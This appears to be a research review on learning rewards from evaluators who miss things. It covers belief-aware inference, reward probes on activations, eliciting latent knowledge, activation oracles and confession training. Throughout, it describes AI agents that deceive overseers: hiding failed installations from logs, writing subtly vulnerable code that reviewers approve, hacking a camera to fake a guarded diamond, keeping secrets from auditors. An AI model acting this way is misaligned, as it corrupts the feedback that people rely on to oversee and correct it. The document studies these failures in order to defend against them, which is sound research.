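Lang and Forré illustrate the condition with an evaluator who reviews four code samples and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that such an evaluator values working code at 5 points, readability at 2 and a vulnerability at −10.

| Code sample | True features | Perceived features | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
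| Empty file | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Messy program | Does its job | Does its job | 5 | 5 |
| Tidy program | Does its job, readable | Does its job, readable | 7 | 7 |
| Tidy program with a subtle flaw | Does its job, readable, vulnerable | Does its job, readable | −3 | 7 |

The learner knows all the true and perceived features and has to infer their values. It correctly infers 5 points for doing the job and 2 for readability. But the evaluator perceives no vulnerability in any of the four samples, so the ratings are consistent with a vulnerability being worth −10, 0 or +10. At +10, the flawed program would be worth 17 points, and an agent trained on that return would put vulnerabilities into its code on purpose.

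The belief model in this example is perfect. The learner knows that the last program is vulnerable and that the evaluator missed it, so it does not treat the high rating as evidence about vulnerabilities. Naive reward inference would conclude from the same rating that vulnerabilities are harmless, which is wrong but less dangerous than +10.

Now add a fifth sample, a messy program with a password written openly in the code. The evaluator notices the vulnerability and rates the program 5 − 10 = −5. Comparing it with the messy program that has no vulnerability shows that a vulnerability costs 10 points. The learner can now calculate the value of the flawed tidy program from three other samples:

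tidy program + messy program with the password − messy program = 7 + (−5) − 5 = −3.

The evaluator still misses the subtle flaw and rates that program 7, but the learner can correct this rating using just one vulnerability that the evaluator did recognize.

Evaluators must therefore recognize every kind of harm at least once, but not every instance. A false alarm would also be enough. If the evaluator wrongly thought a safe program was vulnerable, the learner could infer from that rating how much a vulnerability should lower the reward, provided it accounted for the mistake.

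The evaluator's recognition of the harm has to be distinguishable from their perception of other features. If the evaluator noticed vulnerabilities only in programs that also ran slowly, and perceived slowness nowhere else, the ratings would determine only the combined penalty for the two. Faint recognition magnifies errors, as small suspicions do in the installer example.

Evaluators differ in what they count as one kind of harm. Someone who minds a subtle flaw much more than an exposed password has two features in mind, so a developer can't infer their reaction to the flaw from their reaction to the password. A developer can include an obvious example of every known kind of vulnerability in the samples, but this doesn't cover an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

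### Replacing the true belief model with a broader one

A developer rarely knows exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Covering relaxes this requirement. An assumed belief model, with true strengths λ′ and perceived strengths ε′, covers the real one if for every list of values v there is a list v′ such that

λ′(s) · v′ = λ(s) · v for every trajectory s, and ε′(o) · v′ = ε(o) · v for every observation o.

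When the assumed model covers the real one, it can reproduce both the real return and the real ratings whatever the evaluator's values are, possibly with different features. For example, suppose the evaluator thinks only of vulnerabilities in general, while the assumed model distinguishes exposed passwords from flaws in handling user input. The assumed model covers the real one because it can give both kinds of vulnerability the same value.

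Lang and Forré prove that a covering model with no ambiguity of its own lets the learner recover the correct return. Covering guarantees that some list v′ produces both the real ratings and the real return. The learner may find a different list that fits the ratings, but without ambiguity every list that fits gives the same return, so the learner still recovers the real one.

This argument requires both conditions, but adding features makes covering easier while giving the ratings more to determine. In the code example, separating passwords from input flaws brings the ambiguity back. The fifth sample still shows that an exposed password carries a 10-point penalty, but if the subtle flaw concerns user input, its penalty is again undetermined. The learner would need another sample in which the evaluator notices an input flaw, or a prior assumption that the two kinds of flaw are about equally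 bad.

A model with too few features, or the wrong perceived strengths, can fit the ratings perfectly without covering. On the original four samples, naive inference fits if a vulnerability is worth 0, and it leaves no ambiguity. But it can't give the flawed program a true value of −3 and a rating of 7, because it treats true value and rating as the same thing. The fifth sample reveals the mistake, because a vulnerability would have to subtract 0 from one program's value and 10 from the other's.

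Covering holds exactly when each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the assumed model's features, with the same weights for what happened and for what the evaluator perceived. The assumed features don't need names, and nobody has to know the weights, so the internal workings of a language model could, at least in principle, serve as the list of features.

### The reward-probe proposal

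As it reads a text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has worked out about the text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Lang and Forré propose fitting a probe to an evaluator's ratings:

1. Give the language model what the evaluator saw, under conditions that make it share the evaluator's blind spots, and record its activations.
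2. Fit a linear probe that predicts the evaluator's ratings from those activations. This is the reward probe.
3. Give the model the full trajectory, without the blind spots, and record its activations again.
4. Apply the same probe to the new activations, and train the agent on the result.

In the code example, the probe would learn from the exposed password that vulnerabilities are bad. In step 1, the activations for the tidy but flawed program should contain no sign of a vulnerability, so its high rating does not mislead the probe. In step 3, if the model can recognize the vulnerability, it appears in the activations and the probe deducts the 10 points.

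The proposal removes the need to list the possible beliefs by hand, which Li and colleagues objected to, but it replaces a short list with a very long one. The activations of a model with 8 billion parameters typically contain thousands of numbers at each position in the text, so thousands of suitably varied ratings might be needed to determine all the weights. Standard fitting methods favor small weights when the data don't determine them, so they would usually treat a harm that nobody noticed as roughly neutral, unless the model represents it similarly to something the evaluator likes.

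### Giving a model the evaluator's blind spots

Lang and Forré suggest three ways to carry out step 1. A developer can withhold from the model the information the evaluator didn't have, prompt the model to think like the evaluator, or use an earlier checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved before it had learned as much.

Withholding information from the model suits the installer example. A model given only the quiet log has to estimate whether the log hides a failure, just as the evaluator does. However, its estimate may differ from the evaluator's. If it rates a hidden failure as much more likely than the evaluator does, the agent would learn to hide its errors, as it can whenever the evaluator's suspicion is overestimated.

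Withholding information doesn't work for the code example, because the evaluator had the whole program but lacked the skill to find the flaw. An earlier checkpoint might miss the flaw too, but a half-trained language model may also overlook things that are obvious to people or find flaws that few people would. Later training can also change how the model represents a vulnerability, so a probe fitted to the early version may no longer measure the same thing in the final one.

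A prompt avoids that problem because the same model does both steps. It works only if thinking like the evaluator changes the model's activations as well as its output. If the model outputs what a careless reviewer would say but still represents the vulnerability at full strength, the reward probe receives the true features alongside the mistaken rating, as in naive inference.

The damage depends on how often evaluators miss the harm. If they notice one vulnerability in ten, a least-squares fit with the right values for the other features sets the penalty for a vulnerability at 1 point instead of 10. A tidy but vulnerable program then scores 6, more than the 5 for a safe but messy one.

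### Does role-play change what a model represents?

The most direct evidence is unfavorable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had language models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin in 1882. In that role, a model denies all knowledge of DNA. The researchers measured whether the model's internal representation of truth changed along with its answers. Prompts, examples of the character's answers and fine-tuning on the persona all produced convincing characters but left the representations largely unchanged. More intensive character training began to change them, most clearly in larger models.

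To simulate a reviewer who misses vulnerabilities, the model has to set aside something it knows, just as it must to simulate Darwin. If the result carries over, a prompt will not create the blind spot that step 1 needs, and a developer would have to train a separate simulator of the evaluator. That would again raise the question of whether the simulator and the original model represent features in the same way.

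Other experiments found much larger changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They fitted a linear classifier to separate true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then gave the model prewritten conversations in which it appeared to have taken on a role. In one, it described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god.

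By the end of that conversation, the classifier labeled false answers about chakras as true and true ones as false, while its readings for general facts were mostly unchanged. The model's own accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. In a conversation where two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the classifier's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing.

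Lampinen and colleagues present these reversals as a problem for anyone reading a model's activations. For step 1, though, such a selective change would be useful, since the simulated evaluator's view should replace the model's own only where the two differ. The change was much weaker after a story that was clearly fiction, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change. The study covered only a few conversations, none of which simulated a person assessing an AI's work. A brief instruction to judge code like a hurried reviewer may have as little effect as the Darwin prompts.

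The same sensitivity to context could also cause errors in step 3, where the model is supposed to represent what really happened. An agent may repeatedly write in its transcript that the code is secure. If that leads the model to represent insecure code as secure, the reward probe will overrate that code, and training will favor agents that write such transcripts.

A model can also represent someone else's belief without adopting it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which two models with about 7 billion parameters read stories about characters with false beliefs. Linear probes could recover both the character's belief and what was true in the story from the models' activations. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, so the models were probably using this information.

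This complicates the reward-probe proposal. If different parts of the activations represent the evaluator's belief that the code is safe and the fact that it isn't, a probe fitted to ratings will learn to read the belief. In step 3 there is no evaluator to simulate, so the part the probe reads may be empty or still contain the evaluator's mistake. But a developer who could read the evaluator's beliefs directly might use them as the perceived strengths ε(o), and read the true strengths from the part that represents the facts. The developer would need to check separately that both parts represent the same features on the same scale.

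### Are the concepts linear?

Covering requires each feature the evaluator cares about to be a fixed weighted sum of activations. Experiments on truth suggest this can be approximately right. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues built a largely linear classifier in 2024 that identified true statements with 94% accuracy from the activations of Llama-3-8B. They tested it on unambiguous truths and lies, but "contains a vulnerability" is a harder concept. A learned reward also has to withstand an agent trained to score highly on it, and a 6% error rate would leave many misclassified programs for such an agent to find.

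A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) asked models to judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to a follow-up, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), probes could predict the answer the model was about to give under all three. A model that simulates an evaluator will likewise represent the rating it is about to give, which is the easiest thing for a reward probe to find and predicts the evaluator's ratings very well. But that rating is an overall judgment rather than a set of features, so applying the probe to the full trajectory could just return the language model's own opinion of the agent's work. A developer might reduce this risk by recording the activations before asking for any rating.

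Lampinen and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when their first classifier, fitted without any surrounding conversation, reversed after they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. They suspected the classifier measured which answer was appropriate instead of which was true. They added opposite-day examples to the training data, but the new classifier still reversed in longer role-play conversations. Testing a reward probe in a few contexts would therefore not show that it works in others.

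### Are values linear, and are they stable?

The model also assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the return. This works when the evaluator is uncertain about a feature, because someone who sees a 50% chance of a vulnerability can deduct half the penalty. It fails when features affect each other's value. For example, a vulnerability matters far more in a bank's payment system than in a script that someone will run once and delete.

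A developer can add a combined feature, "vulnerable and in long-term use". Its perceived strength then has to come from the evaluator's beliefs about both parts together, because an evaluator who gives each part a 50% chance could give the combination any probability from 0 to 50%. Twenty features also form 190 pairs, and the ratings can determine a relevant pair's value only if the evaluator recognizes that pair somewhere. Using a neural network's activations helps only if the network already represents the combinations.

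Ratings preserve very little of this information. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that people weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and clarity when they choose between two responses, but the reward model receives only the choice. Evaluators also weigh these qualities differently, so pooling their ratings would give a probe an average that may describe none of them.

More fundamentally, evaluators may not have fixed values to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on behavioral science to argue that evaluators' responses collected for training often express no real preference. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people who had compared AI responses failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences. Reward models learned from the resulting errors with no visible change in the usual performance measures.

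Random inconsistency would matter little, since it averages out over many ratings. Inconsistency that depends on the program is more harmful, because this method takes the deduction for a vulnerability the evaluator noticed and applies it to programs where they missed one. If people deduct 10 points for an exposed password mainly because it looks careless, the deduction doesn't measure how much they would mind a subtle flaw once they understood it. The developer could check by explaining some subtle flaws to evaluators and seeing whether they deduct the same amount.

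### No experiment has tested the whole proposal

Lang and Forré's reward probe is a theoretical proposal that they did not test. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 has fitted a probe to mistaken evaluators' ratings, applied it to a fuller account of what the AI did, and checked whether the result was closer to the evaluators' real values. The studies of truth and role-play test individual assumptions of the proposal on other tasks.

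Similar work tests different things. An earlier workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, also models what evaluators know, but by adjusting the formula for their choices. Zolnouri and Cayci ran synthetic experiments on reward learning from a partial view, but the beliefs in them are the learner's, not the evaluators'. The closest practical work is *Features as Rewards* (2026), which draws training rewards from a language model's internal features. Its reward labels depend on whether the evidence supports a claim and whether the model then keeps, corrects or retracts it. The paper doesn't infer values from people who were wrong about what they saw.

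A first test could use programs with known flaws, some obvious and some subtle, and ratings from people who miss most of the subtle flaws. For each of the three ways of creating blind spots, the researchers would fit a probe to activations recorded that way. They would fit another probe to ordinary activations, which amounts to naive inference. If the proposal works, its probes should give the subtly flawed programs lower scores than the naive probe does, without also giving lower scores to the safe programs.

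## Whether the correction depends on extracting what the AI knows

With a model of an evaluator's beliefs, a developer can work out how much the evaluator would mind a vulnerability they missed, but not which programs contain one. The reward-probe proposal gets that information from a language model's activations. It may be that every version of belief-aware inference needs such a source. The argument that it does has four premises:

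1. A belief model shows what an evaluator thought had happened, and so what they value.
2. Rewarding the right behavior also requires knowing what did happen.
3. On hard tasks, no person or log supplies this information, and the AI's internal state may be the best source.
4. Using that source requires translating the AI's representations into terms that people value.

If all four premises are true, belief-aware inference works on hard tasks only if developers can elicit latent knowledge, meaning information about what happened that an AI represents internally but does not necessarily report. The premise about values fails when the ratings leave a harmful ambiguity, but resolving that ambiguity would not supply the missing facts. The dependence on latent knowledge comes from the other three premises, and each has exceptions.

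### The vault with a hacked camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they are expected to like best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway, so the videos look the same.

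The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict what the camera will show once it stops showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra output trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply the right answers for simple cases, and the hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge. But two very different reporters would get every simple case right:

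- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human concepts and answers from that.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when a person would be fooled, which is when the developer needs the reporter. If training produces the human simulator, the AI still gains by faking what the camera shows. Mistakes in the training answers make training more likely to produce the human simulator, because it reproduces them. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 questions, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfectly accurate direct translator matches only 980.

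Christiano and colleagues looked for better training labels. For each idea, they played both a "builder", who proposes a strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it fails.

| Who labels the training cases | How the strategy can fail |
|---|---|
| A person who watches the video | The reporter imitates what that person would conclude |
| A person who did the tampering | The reporter imitates someone who checks for every trick that people know |
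| A person whose AI assistants do scientific research | The reporter imitates the best understanding those assistants can reach on the same computing budget |
| A person who adopts whatever model of the world best predicts the video | That model may contain nothing recognizable as a diamond, so the person can't label anything |

For example, suppose people could find a hundred flaws in the camera's software. Someone who tampers using flaw 9 knows what happened, while an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. Labels from the person who tampered therefore rule out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that imitates a person checking all hundred flaws. That second reporter fails once the AI finds a flaw that no human could have found.

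The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published this work, later held a contest for solutions. One honorable mention in *ELK prize results* proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. If two worlds have identical camera views, the human simulator must give the same answers in both, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A direct translator, however, can tell them apart. The difficulty is that a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with something unimportant, such as the temperature of the vault.

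ARC rejects a strategy as soon as it finds one plausible case of failure, however unlikely. Its analysis therefore shows that these strategies aren't guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training would produce the human simulator. Whether it would depends on how real networks learn.

### Belief-aware inference needs both reporters

Training a reporter fails if it produces a human simulator instead of a direct translator. Belief-aware inference deliberately builds a human simulator, because it requires a model of what the evaluator concluded from each observation. In the feature model, the human simulator would report the perceived strengths ε(o), and the direct translator would report the true strengths λ(s). The learner uses ε(o) to interpret ratings and λ(s) to calculate rewards.

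Suppose an evaluator values a safe diamond at 10 and a stolen one at 0. When the camera shows the diamond, they are 98% sure it is there, so they rate the video 9.8. They rate an empty pedestal 0. A learner with an accurate human simulator accounts for the evaluator's 98% confidence and correctly infers that a safe diamond is worth 9.8/0.98 = 10.

Now the AI lets the diamond be taken and hacks the camera. With a direct translator, the learner assigns this episode a reward of 0. Without one, it rewards the hack even if it has a perfect model of the evaluator. Its only estimate of whether the diamond is there is the evaluator's 98%, so it assigns 9.8, as naive reward inference would.

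Training on this episode therefore does require knowledge of what happened, but the learner doesn't always need complete knowledge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* assumes a learned return function that takes whole trajectories as input. Lang and Forré acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in complex environments, and suggest a theory in which the learner also has only a partial view. Any view better than the evaluator's would improve the reward on some episodes, but the agent would then gain by fooling the learner instead of the evaluator.

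A reporter's average accuracy poorly predicts whether this will happen. Suppose the reporter detects 95% of camera hacks, and honest guarding saves the diamond 90% of the time. A randomly chosen hack gets an average reward of 0.05 · 10 = 0.5, compared with 9 for honest guarding, so training at first favors guarding. But if the agent finds a hack that the reporter always misses, that hack gets a reward of 10 every time, and training favors it from then on.

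A developer could also avoid relying on the AI's latent knowledge by calculating rewards only on tasks where the facts are available. Ratings of misleading observations would still help establish what evaluators value, and the agent would learn from correctly scored episodes. Its behavior on harder tasks would depend on how well that training generalizes. That might be enough, but the correction would not apply to the tasks where evaluators are most likely to be misled.

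### When a complete record is enough

In the CUDA example, the correction doesn't require extracting anything from the AI. The agent discards the error message, but the computer still registers that the command failed, and the developer can record the failure separately. The evaluator lacks this information only because nobody included it in the log.

Lang and Forré recommend starting with such cases, which they call "pure partial observability". In these cases, a more capable model is no better than the evaluator at working out what the log leaves out. The same language model can therefore stand in for the evaluator when it reads only the log, and supply the facts when it reads the complete record. They point out that this is almost ordinary RLHF, except that in the naive version the reward model is given the complete record while it learns from ratings of the log.

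A complete record isn't enough when nobody can interpret it. A program's full text contains all its vulnerabilities, but rereading it won't help a reviewer who doesn't recognize them. In the vault, the AI might exploit a physical effect that no human knows about, so that nobody could tell the diamond was gone even with every sensor reading on file.

The AI might not know either. Christiano and colleagues infer that the predictor represents tampering from its correct prediction of the tampered video. This reasoning applies to a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, but an agent trained by trial and error can learn to write code that reviewers approve of without representing the flaws they miss. Eliciting that agent's knowledge would reveal nothing about the flaws.

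The knowledge doesn't have to come from the agent. Lang and Forré use a separate language model, which they assume is very capable. Such a model would still have to recognize the particular flaw, and the developer would still have to get the answer out of it.

### A translation that only has to exist

ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Lang and Forré's proposal seems to avoid this. Their theory requires a linear translation from the model's activations to the evaluator's features to exist, but nobody has to find it. If the presence of the diamond is a weighted sum of activations, then 10 times that sum is also a weighted sum, and a probe can learn it directly from ratings without the developer identifying which activations represent the diamond.

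The proposal also addresses one of the problems Christiano and colleagues describe. When they train a reporter, an evaluator's mistaken label counts against the direct translator because it contradicts the facts. In Lang and Forré's method, the model is supposed to share the evaluator's mistake while the probe is trained, so a fooled evaluator's high rating doesn't count against a probe that reads whether the diamond is there.

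The probe can still learn to read the wrong thing. Suppose the activations include two numbers, one for whether the diamond is there and one for whether a person would think so. For simplicity, assume the evaluator trusts the camera completely. While the model simulates this evaluator, both numbers are 1 when the camera shows the diamond and 0 when it shows an empty pedestal. Any two weights that add up to 10 then fit the ratings perfectly.

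When the model receives the whole trajectory of a hack, its number for whether the diamond is really there is 0, but its number for whether a person would think so is 1. The reward for the hack therefore equals the weight the probe gave to the second number. A fitting method that favors small weights gives each number a weight of 5, so the hack earns 5 points and actually saving the diamond earns 10. If honest guarding saves the diamond less than half the time, the agent learns to hack the camera.

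Lang and Forré's theorem excludes this case, because it assumes that the ratings leave no ambiguity. The choice between the two kinds of reporter therefore still depends on whether the ratings can determine the weights. In this example, someone who knows that the camera is hacked would give 0 to a video that shows the diamond, and that rating would determine the weights, leaving none for appearances. But this amounts to collecting labels from the person who did the tampering, and it can fail in the same way. The activations may also represent what a well-informed person would think, and a probe that reads this would fit those ratings too.

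### What a belief model would add to working elicitation

Lang and colleagues also mention using an AI's knowledge by letting evaluators question the AI before they rate it. They note that this might make a belief model unnecessary, but would still require translating the AI's concepts into human ones. If the translation were reliable, an evaluator could learn that the camera was hacked and give the episode 0, and ordinary RLHF would learn the right reward. When an evaluator knows and understands everything relevant, the trajectory they believe occurred is the true one, so a belief model has nothing to correct.

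Real evaluators might not fully believe the reporter. Suppose it correctly reports that the diamond is gone, but the evaluator still sees a 20% chance that the diamond is safe. They would rate the episode 0.2 · 10 = 2. Naive inference would give every such hack 2 points, but a learner that accounts for the evaluator's doubt can infer that a stolen diamond is worth 0.

A belief model would also help decide what to tell evaluators. An agent that runs hundreds of commands produces more facts than anyone has time to read, and the most useful are those that would change the rating most. If an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a vulnerability that would lower their rating by 10 points, learning the truth changes the rating by 5. If they are 90% sure that a program is readable, and readability adds 2 points, learning that they are right changes it by only 0.2. Finding the most useful facts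 requires knowing both what happened and what the evaluator already believes.

Developers also have many ratings from people who had no reporter to consult. A belief model could reinterpret those ratings so that developers don't have to pay for new ones. These uses are helpful, but much smaller than the role belief-aware inference was meant to have. The better elicitation works, the less there is to correct. If elicitation fails and no record shows what happened, the developer has no facts to base the correction on. The correction is most useful when a developer can find out more than the evaluator knew but can't easily show it to them.

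### Secrets with known answers

The simplest way to elicit knowledge is to fit a linear probe to statements that researchers know to be true or false. Bürger and colleagues achieved 94% accuracy, which shows that language models represent something closely related to truth. But the labels came from people who knew the answers, so a probe would score just as well if it detected what an informed person would say rather than what the model takes to be true. Lampinen and colleagues also found reversals during role-play, which show that such a probe can fail when the context changes.

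In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret using evidence from various elicitation methods.

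Methods that read the models' activations helped the auditor, but text-based methods worked better. The most effective was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This is encouraging because it requires no access to the model's internals. However, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and the researchers knew the answer. A developer who doesn't suspect a hacked camera has no reason to start an answer with "I hacked the camera by", and a model that completes the sentence may be making something up.

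### Models that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one from a copy of the model under study. They inserted the activations at marked positions in the copy's prompt, next to a question. They trained the copy on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

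They then tested the oracles on the models from the secret-keeping study, whose activations the oracles had not been trained on. The oracle was right about the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method, and scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52% for the earlier method. It also beat the best text-based method on two of the three kinds of secret. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right for models with openly available weights and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

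These oracles can recover information that appears nowhere in the text, which is what elicitation requires. But they are wrong most of the time on several of these tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles often answer with little basis.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) identifies two ways an oracle can look better than it is. It can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, or answer from its own general knowledge. The researchers designed three tasks on which reconstructing the text wouldn't help. The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, detect that a model had changed its answer to please the user, and identify what was missing from a logic puzzle. It performed at or near chance on all three. On the arithmetic problems, it gave the same few numbers whatever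 the question.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that part of this failure was due to poor calibration. The oracle tended to answer "no" to every yes-or-no question, so its accuracy at detecting answers changed to please the user was 50%. But given one case where the right answer was yes and one where it was no, it assigned "yes" a higher probability in the first case about 83% of the time. This is a fair point, although turning those probabilities into verdicts requires a cutoff, and choosing a cutoff normally requires some cases with known answers. The point doesn't apply to the arithmetic task, where the oracle had to produce a number.

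Bauer and colleagues also improved the training data. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle had to answer it from activations recorded during the first part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The method is useful because the model's own later text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to know it in advance. But this limits the method to things the model goes on to write, so there is no label for the camera hack if the model never mentions it.

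The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. With it, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were correct. Out of 100 questions, the filter reduces the number of wrong answers from about 53 to 1 and the number of right ones from about 47 to 18. The filter can remove random guesses but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time, so it would not catch a human simulator, whose answers would be perfectly consistent.

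Natural language autoencoders don't need labeled answers for their main training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an AI's activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. In principle, this favors descriptions of what the AI represents over descriptions of what a person would believe. A description that left out the hacked camera would make the reconstruction worse, provided the hack noticeably changes the activation.

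That condition matters because the reconstructions accounted for only 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The description could omit a fact represented in the rest without making the reconstruction much worse. The descriptions also contain false details, though these usually fit the general subject. Claims that recur across neighboring words are more likely to be true.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When an early version answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. The description was useful as a lead, and the training data provided independent evidence.

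Such evidence isn't always available. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this directly, because a model's beliefs are unobservable, so they checked it indirectly. Signs of this belief were more common in test conversations than in real use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the method detects a real difference on average, but it doesn't show whether the description of any single conversation is correct, which matters because a training reward has to be correct for individual episodes.

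A tool that reads a model's activations can also learn to miss what it is supposed to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles trained on the activations of models that keep a secret word. Instead of getting better at reading those models, an oracle could develop a blind spot for the secret concept. This suggests that training an oracle on the agent it will audit can make it less reliable, and that the developer wouldn't notice without already knowing the secret.

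### Confessions rewarded separately

A developer can also reward the AI for reporting what it knows. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 to write a confession after its main answer, describing how fully it had followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

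When the model lied or left out its failings in the main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The tests covered inventing facts, ignoring instructions, scheming and exploiting flaws in the reward. The results show that a model can give a better account of its behavior when the account doesn't affect its other rewards.

The grader still has to recognize honesty. Joglekar and colleagues argue that the method works as long as telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. An admission often points the grader to something it can check, such as a particular command, while a false denial gives it no such lead. If the grader couldn't detect the hack at all, a denial may earn as much as the truth, or more if the truth sounds implausible. Honesty then depends on habits the model learned in cases the grader could check.

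Using confessions in belief-aware inference creates a further conflict. A model can confess safely because confessing doesn't change the reward for its main answer, but belief-aware inference would use what the model confesses to change that reward. If a concealed hack earns 10 points and a confessed one earns 0, the model again has a reason to stay silent. A developer could avoid this by using confessions only to learn what evaluators tend to miss, and calculating rewards from other evidence. But the developer lacks that evidence on the hardest tasks.

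## Giving evaluators more to see and tools to see it with

Belief-aware inference corrects for the evaluator's limited view afterwards. A developer can instead improve the view, so that the ratings need less correction. This means changing the observation O(s) and keeping ordinary RLHF.

A developer can show evaluators more of the record of what the agent did, or give them an AI assistant that helps them make sense of it, for instance by criticizing the agent's work or debating it with another AI. A developer can also have a second model read the whole record and report problems, in which case the evaluator may never open the record. These methods all require a record that contains the decisive facts and evaluators who can use what they are shown. Where an AI helps, its mistakes must also not favor the agent.

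### One more line in the log

In the installer example, the agent hides a failed installation by discarding the error message. Suppose the developer sets up the computer to add a line to the log whenever an installation fails, whatever the agent does with the message. The evaluator now recognizes a hidden failure and rates it −5. If installations succeed half the time, hiding errors earns 3.0 on average and logging them earns 3.5, so the agent learns to log its errors. Both averages match the true values. The developer doesn't need to know how suspicious the evaluator is or how much they dislike concealment.

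The line can also stop the pointless attempts that an agent is encouraged to make when a suspicious evaluator underrates quitting. An evaluator who knows that every failure leaves a line can conclude from a quiet log that the agent quit, and will give quitting the 1 point it deserves. But an evaluator who doesn't know about the new line, or doesn't trust it, will still suspect that a quiet log hides a failure.

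The line may achieve little if the log runs to thousands of lines. Say the evaluator finds it with probability d. If they miss it, they see what looks like a quiet log and suspect a hidden failure with probability p. On average, they then give a hidden failure a probability of

d + (1 − d) · p.

If training averages their ratings, it rewards hiding errors unless this number is above 5/6, the same threshold as before. An evaluator who is 50% suspicious must therefore find the line more than two thirds of the time. If reading the log without finding anything lowers their suspicion to 20%, they must find the line 79% of the time.

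### What people find in long records

People often miss errors in such records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. The participants supervised several tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final answer was wrong in ten of the twelve completed attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and in five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. Participants called the record verbose and repetitive.

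The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the record, again with 12 people per study. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and a flowchart shows the process without the details of each step. The final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but in the installer example this added confidence would lower p, so evaluators would have to find the line more often to deter hiding.

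A larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks. Others had evidence of the defect but misread it, so a fuller record would not have helped them.

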